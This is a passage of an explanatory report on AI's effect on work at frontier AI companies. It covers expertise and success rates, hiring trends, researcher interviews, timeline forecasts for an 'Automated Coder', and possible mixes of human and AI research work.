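These figures compare sessions of the same kind and value from the same month, but expertise may not have caused the whole difference. The model inferred expertise partly from how often the person and Claude each had to correct the other, and a person may look more knowledgeable simply because the session went well.

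A background in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Anthropic's non-technical staff were already doing this kind of work in 2025, when they used Claude Code just over half the time to fix faults such as network problems.

The split between deciding what to do and working out how to do it probably carries over to AI companies, because their staff describe the same split. The study's success rates don't carry over, because research results seldom come with a test they can pass, and people at a frontier developer work with models that outsiders can't use yet. Most of the gain in the study came from moving from novice to intermediate. Nearly everyone in a core research team is past that point, so the study provides little evidence about how much an exceptional researcher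 adds over a competent one.

### What has happened to hiring?

There is little good evidence on whom the developers hire. None of the leading companies appears to publish its hires by seniority or type of work. Anthropic's headcount has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, so AI hasn't made the company smaller, but it may still have changed the mix of seniority and types of work among its hires.

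Job advertisements show growth in commercial roles. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found a fast increase in "go-to-market" roles, which involve selling products and getting customers to use them. A notable example is the "forward deployed engineer", who works directly with a customer to put AI systems into use. An undated newsletter post, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, put sales and similar jobs at about 40% of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI was advertising 12.5 times as many jobs for forward deployed engineers as Anthropic, which relied more on ordinary salespeople. With revenue growing this fast, the companies would need more of these people whether or not agents were doing the research.

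The evidence on junior staff is mixed and mostly concerns other companies:

- Hiring of new graduates and other entry-level staff has fallen by about 65% since 2019 at 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta, according to a report by the investment firm SignalFire that Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) describes.
- AI start-ups are choosing older workers with top degrees over entry-level candidates, as Burleigh (2026), in *Tech used to be a mecca for young talent*, reports.
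- The data company Coresignal found the opposite at companies at the centre of AI development, which were not cutting junior office jobs disproportionately.

A comparison with 2019 includes several years before coding agents existed, so AI can't explain the whole fall. Alphabet and Meta also employ far more people in advertising, phones and social media than in building frontier models.

There is good reason to expect fewer junior jobs at AI companies, because beginners have usually been given the fully specified tasks that agents do best. But a company that stops hiring beginners will later have to find experienced staff elsewhere, and one senior engineer in Anthropic's study thought the tools were making junior colleagues more productive and bolder. Nobody outside the companies can yet say which of these considerations is affecting junior hiring more.

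### Where company and academic researchers disagree

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (published March 2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five came from non-profits and the rest of the industry.

Seventeen of them described a similar path, in which AI systems first speed up coding, then take over parts of the research while people still set the general direction, and finally run whole research cycles on their own. One professor expected that "the human will become the bottleneck" at that point and that companies would try to remove people from the process.

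The company researchers mostly thought steady improvement would be enough to get there, while the academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. Much of the disagreement was about ideas. Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, separated having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate, as Owen's interviewees had in 2024. Two thought AI systems could produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. A PhD student pointed out that valuable ideas are rare exceptions, while models tend to learn what is typical.

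Each group had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers had seen earlier predictions about the limits of AI fail, and thought academics were too far from the work to have noticed. Sceptics replied that companies exaggerate because they have to impress investors. People who believe in rapid progress also tend to leave universities for the companies, so the two groups would disagree even if neither workplace changed anyone's mind.

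The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. The PhD student who doubted that current models could have groundbreaking ideas also expected AI systems to make pre-training significantly more efficient within one or two years. They could do that through many modest improvements, without inventing anything like the transformer.

Events since the interviews support the company view of execution. The systems participants discussed could manage software tasks of one or two hours, but by spring 2026 METR was measuring a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The argument about ideas remains unsettled. The interviews can't resolve it because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and Field and colleagues don't claim that the sample represents the whole field.

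### Forecasts and their conditions

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI progress. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI first automates coding, then research taste (the ability to choose good experiments), and finally improves itself until it far surpasses people. A system that could both code and choose experiments as well as the best people would amount to an automated researcher.

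The first milestone is the "Automated Coder". A leading company reaches it when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, though it might well prefer to keep both. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

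In August, the AI Futures Project added a simple way to estimate the date from coding uplift, the number of times faster engineers code with AI. The method assumes that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling every five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Those guesses imply a wait of about 21 months, until roughly May 2028. The estimate depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well. The wait would be 33 months if the current uplift were only 1.2, and 13 months if it were 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring.

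The group also extrapolated time horizons and company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this reassuring, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The same people chose the assumptions for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen ones that fit what they already believed. His colleague Eli Lifland forecasts later dates than the model does, partly because the group's previous model gave dates that were too early.

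The order of the milestones is uncertain too. Another member, Brendan Halstead, cites early results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If those results hold up, models may acquire some kinds of research taste before they can do all the coding.

METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) predicts a slower path to nearly full automation. Its model uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't rely on full automation of coding or superhuman research taste. When OpenAI announced its research intern in September 2026, it was aiming for an automated AI researcher sooner, by March 2028.

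| Source and date | Milestone | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, February 2026 | More than 99% of AI R&D automated | Late 2032 (median) | Compute and methods keep improving at current rates |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (median) | The group had not yet made clear whether it allowed for slowdowns |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% chance by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress goes as fast as is technically feasible |
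| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company's target, with no stated probability |

The August condition leaves out any delay that governments or the companies might impose. If they agreed to slow down, the milestone could come years later without proving the forecast wrong.

### Three possible mixes of human work

Forecasts like these predict when AI systems will be able to do certain things, but companies that reach the same milestone could still use people in quite different ways.

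| Mix | What would have to be true | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| People set the direction and AI executes | AI systems stay clearly worse than people at choosing goals, and developers can't score good choices cheaply enough to train on them | Building and running experiments reach level 5 on Epoch AI's scale while deciding what to research stays at 2 or 3 |
| People mainly verify and authorise | AI systems choose about as well as people, but companies or governments won't accept their decisions unchecked | Agents propose most new experiments, and people make far fewer than 70% of planning decisions |
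| Human work concentrates in physical infrastructure, outside expertise and accountability | AI systems do most of the research and the checking, but can't build data centres, replace experts in other fields or take legal responsibility | Research staff numbers stop growing for a year or more while research compute and spending on outside experts keep rising |

The first mix is closest to the present, and Anthropic thinks it is the most likely in the near future. The company's employees, working with Claude, already come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than it can pursue. Someone has to turn most of them down, so good judgement becomes more valuable.

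It is less clear how many people this would employ. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan was optimistic in a July 2026 keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* He estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and understanding the result well enough to take responsibility for it, and he thinks both are growing as code becomes easier to produce. Earlier programming tools also made engineers much more productive, yet employment grew enormously because people wanted more software. The comparison works better for software than for frontier research, where the supply of chips limits how much more work people can take on.

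Parts of the second mix also already exist. In Anthropic's 2025 study, one engineer estimated that at least 70% of their work had become reviewing and revising code. The danger is that reviewers begin approving work without properly checking it. If they reject fewer of the agents' proposals over time, the agents may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention. A company could find out which by adding known mistakes to the agents' work and counting how many its reviewers catch. This mix also depends on people keeping skills they would rarely practise.

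In the third mix, chips, power and buildings would limit how fast AI progresses. A company researcher told Field and colleagues that developers have far less expertise in every field outside AI, which gives them strong reasons to trade with the rest of the world instead of automating everything themselves. The growing number of sales jobs is a poor early sign of this mix because rising revenue explains it equally well. The physical work may not last, since Anthropic expects capable robots to follow quickly if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

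A company could have all three mixes at once. People might only approve the agents' changes to training code, choose the recipe for the next large run themselves, and negotiate for electricity much as they do today.

### Can people choose which work to keep?

Narayanan argues that people can shape these changes, and that researchers should set clear boundaries around the work they want to keep. His main example is peer review, in which scientists judge one another's papers. Automating it would save a lot of time, but he calls this a trap because AI systems would then decide which research counts as good and so control the direction of the field. He also argues that science exists partly to help people understand the world, and that a solution nobody understands doesn't do this even if it works.

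The obvious objection is that a company that reserves a task for people will fall behind if a competitor's agents do it faster and equally well. Universities and conferences have more freedom to choose, since they don't have to release a better model every few months. Narayanan accepts that the outcome he wants isn't guaranteed and says it will take policy and politics, which could bind all the competitors at once.

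Some tasks are also much easier to reserve for people than others. Very large training runs are rare, so requiring senior staff to study and approve each one would take little of their time. But requiring a person to read every line of code would slow the whole company down, and the rule would be hard to keep once a rival dropped it.
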